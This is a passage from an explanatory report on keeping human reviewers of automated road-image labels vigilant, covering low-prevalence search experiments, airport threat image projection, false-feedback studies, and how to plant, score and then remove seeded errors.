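In the second experiment, 160 people looked for either a T or an O. The more often a letter appeared in the probes, the more people improved at finding it. They did not improve at finding a letter that never appeared in the probes.

The last two experiments used one letter in 80% of the probes and the other in 20%. The third tracked the eye movements of 32 people, and the fourth compared probes with and without feedback in 81 people.

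| Targets | Missed without probes | Missed with probes |
|---|---|---|
| Third experiment, both letters | 32.0% | 24.4% |
| Fourth experiment, both letters | 31.3% | 25.6% |
| Fourth experiment, common in probes | 29.5% | 21.1% |
| Fourth experiment, rare in probes | 33.1% | 30.1% (no clear change) |

False alarms showed no clear change in either experiment. In the third experiment, people looked at about as many of the 24 letters when probes were used (17) as when they were not (16), but they looked first at letters that resembled the common probe. The probes apparently changed where people searched more than how long they searched.

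Probes helped even without feedback. The group that got feedback was more accurate overall, but probes didn't clearly help it more, so it may have contained better searchers. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, partly because without it, a person who misses a probe never learns that there was a target.

Unlike a letter T, which looks much the same every time, a wrong road label can be a shifted box, a cyclist labelled "pedestrian" or a stretch of road with nothing marked. So planting wrong vehicle classes would probably not help reviewers find missing pedestrians. The best field evidence comes from airports, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted this system, compared with those that hadn't.

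### Motivation and false feedback

Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, tried to make people more careful, partly by deceiving them. Their five experiments had 20 people per group, none trained to read breast X-rays. Each person searched 500 images, 20 of which (4%) contained a target. The target was a cancer in four experiments and a letter T in the fifth.

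In the first experiment, the researchers told one group that most people miss 20% of cancers but that its members were missing about 40%, a figure the researchers had made up. The table shows how much each group differed from a comparison group, in standard deviations. A difference of 1 means that a typical member of the group falls beyond about 84% of the comparison group.

| Treatment | Missed targets | False alarms |
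|---|---|---|
| False claim of many misses | Fewer (1.63) | More (1.29) |
| False claim of few misses | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| False claim of many misses and false alarms | No clear difference | More (1.03) |
| Signed pledge, letter search | Fewer (0.79) | No clear difference |
| Signed pledge, cancer search | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Message about the task's medical importance | Fewer (0.87) | No clear difference |

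The false criticism made people more willing to report a cancer but no better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. In a queue where few labels are wrong, the additional correct labels that reviewers wrongly change could outweigh the additional errors they catch. The people who signed a pledge also read a statement about why rare targets matter, so the signature itself may have had no effect. All these effects are uncertain because each group had only 20 people.

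False feedback would be wrong in a workplace even if it improved the labels. Volunteers in a half-hour experiment lose little by believing they are bad at finding cancers, but a paid reviewer might fear for her job, and she could lose pay if the invented figure reached her personnel file. In the first experiment, people who got the false criticism also gave the lowest ratings of their own effort and motivation. Reviewers who discovered the deception would have good reason to distrust all later feedback.

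Kunar and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people were sometimes told they had missed a target when there was none. The equivalent for road labels would be telling a reviewer that a correct label was wrong, which could teach her the wrong rule.

A company can explain honestly why the work matters, for example by showing reviewers how a cyclist left unlabeled in a test set can make a worse detector look better. This costs almost nothing, but it is untested on driving data, and professionals may already know how much their work matters.

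### Making seeded errors

For accurate feedback, a company needs cases where it knows the right answer. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a way to test AI judgement in science that would also suit road labels. The tester establishes the answer independently, keeps a verified copy and introduces one known change. For example, two people could label an image blind and resolve any disagreements. A reviewer would then see the same image with one pedestrian's box deleted.

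Deletions matter because missing objects are a common error. When *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers, the first set was too easy. Making good test errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes.

The seeds should include every kind of error that random audits find. If they don't occur in the same proportions as real errors, the company has to weight the results to match. Suppose reviewers catch 50% of seeded missing objects, 60% of misplaced boxes and 95% of wrong classes. If the seeds contain equal numbers of each, the unweighted catch rate is about 68%. If 60% of real errors are missing objects, 30% are misplaced boxes and 10% are wrong classes, the weighted rate is about 58%.

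The most realistic seeds are the model's own mistakes. When an auditor finds one, the company can keep the corrected label and show the original pre-label to a reviewer who hasn't seen the image. These seeds may still be easier to spot than the model's average mistake, because an auditor has already found them.

### Why recognisable seeds overstate the catch rate

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 X-rays from their own airport in which software had inserted threats. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle. In others, it was in a place where no terrorist would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. The share judged unrealistic was 65% when the software had placed the threat among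 loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was inside a bag.

Screeners at the airport caught 88% of the inserted threats. If they caught every unrealistic one, they caught only about 82% of the realistic ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the official rate probably overstates how well screeners find real threats. Comparisons between screeners may still be useful, since those who do better on inserted threats also do better on a certification test.

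Seeded road labels could have similar giveaways. A person who moves a box by hand may leave its edges at suspiciously round pixel values. In a video, deleting a cyclist's box from a single frame makes the box flicker, so the company should delete the whole track unless it wants to test for flicker. It should also avoid reusing images that reviewers might remember.

### How many errors to plant

Becker and colleagues used one probe for every three real displays in their fourth experiment. At that ratio, reviewers would check about 330 seeds for every 1,000 outputs. If 20 of those outputs were wrong and the catch rate rose from 69% to 74%, as it did there, reviewers would catch about one more real error. If they spent that time on another 330 outputs of the same kind instead, they would catch about five more. So seeding this heavily makes sense only if the unreviewed outputs have a far lower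 error rate than the reviewed ones.

Measuring the catch rate takes far fewer seeds. A reviewer who checks 1,000 outputs a day could get 20 seeds a day, or 100 in a working week. If she catches 80 of them, her catch rate on seeds is 80%, give or take 8 percentage points. That isn't precise enough to rank her above a colleague who caught 76, let alone to cut the colleague's pay. It is unknown whether so few seeds would also make reviewers more attentive.

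If every test item contained an error, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Gan and Gan (2026) therefore recommend scoring false alarms as well as misses, which requires some test items whose labels are known to be right (*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*). They also point out that seeds measure only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. A company still needs random audits to find the other kinds and to estimate its flag recall.

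### Giving feedback and removing the seeds

Reviewers should know from the start that their queue contains seeded errors, but not which items they are. After each seed, the screen can show the verified label and circle the error, whether or not the reviewer caught it. This immediate feedback also reveals that the item was a seed, which could help reviewers learn to recognise others. The company could therefore give immediate feedback on some seeds, hold the results of the rest for a weekly report, and estimate the catch rate only from those held back. This safeguard is plausible but untested.

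Each seed needs a hidden identifier. Before anyone uses the batch, software should restore the verified label for every seed, whatever the reviewer did, and check that the number restored matches the number planted. If a company planted 1,000 seeds among 50,000 outputs and reviewers caught 80% of them, forgetting this step would leave 200 deliberate errors in the training data. The software should also exclude the seeds when it counts the batch's errors. If a reviewer changes something else in a seeded image, somebody should check that change, because the verified label may be wrong.

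Dash-cam suppliers should follow a stricter rule and plant only staged clips, or old clips with no link to a current driver's record. If a planted false event were not removed from a driver's record, she could lose her bonus.

### Effort, queue order and pace

Approving and rejecting a label should take equal effort, although extra typing had only a weak effect in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. A labelling tool could offer one key for "right" and one for "wrong", let the reviewer mark a missing object with one click, and leave the drawing to somebody else. No published trial appears to have tested this on road images.

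A company can also mix some randomly chosen, unflagged outputs into the review queue, so that reviewers can't assume every item is suspicious. This design is plausible but unproven. The unflagged outputs can double as part of an audit if reviewers check them carefully enough. But mixing makes errors rarer in the queue, which could lower the share of errors that reviewers catch. In the earlier example, 24% of flagged outputs were wrong, compared with 0.84% of unflagged ones, so an equal mixture would have an error rate of about 12%.

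Becker and colleagues cite experiments that tried to slow people down by making them wait before answering or by showing them the display in two halves. Neither method removed the low-prevalence effect. Showing people which parts of a display they hadn't looked at didn't help either. Asking them to pick the most target-like item in every display removed the effect, but it returned when they then had to decide whether that item was a target.

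The evidence on how long people should work without a break is mixed. A newsletter from CASRA (2018), a centre for security research, describes airport screeners who began to miss more inserted threats after ten minutes when the workload was high. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that the EU limits screening to 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how performance changes over time. Kunar and colleagues cite research suggesting that the performance of experts reading breast X-rays may not decline in this way. A fleet could check whether its reviewers catch fewer seeded errors late in a shift.

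### Choosing and testing reviewers

People differ in how well they find rare targets, and Kunar and colleagues cite research in which older adults showed less of the low-prevalence effect. Choosing reviewers by age would be unfair and imprecise, but a company can test the skill directly. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues did this on a small scale, admitting only people who adjusted the boxes on a practice image to a mean IoU of at least 90% within two attempts. They didn't test whether this selection improved the results.

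A useful test has to be fairly long. According to Gan and Gan, 100 wrong and 100 right items would measure a person's sensitivity (d′) to within about 0.5 in their example, and using 400 right items would narrow this to about 0.3. They propose testing people both with and without the automated checker, because someone who does well with help may have lost the ability to work alone. They cite an observational study of doctors who began using AI to help find growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without AI, the share of examinations in which they found a growth was 28.4% before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards, though a change in patients or effort could also explain the drop.

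Gan and Gan also suggest a minimum amount of regular unaided checking, as nuclear regulators require of reactor operators. Reviewers could get this practice by producing the blind labels that a company collects to measure its model, if the company shares the work among all of them instead of giving it only to the best.
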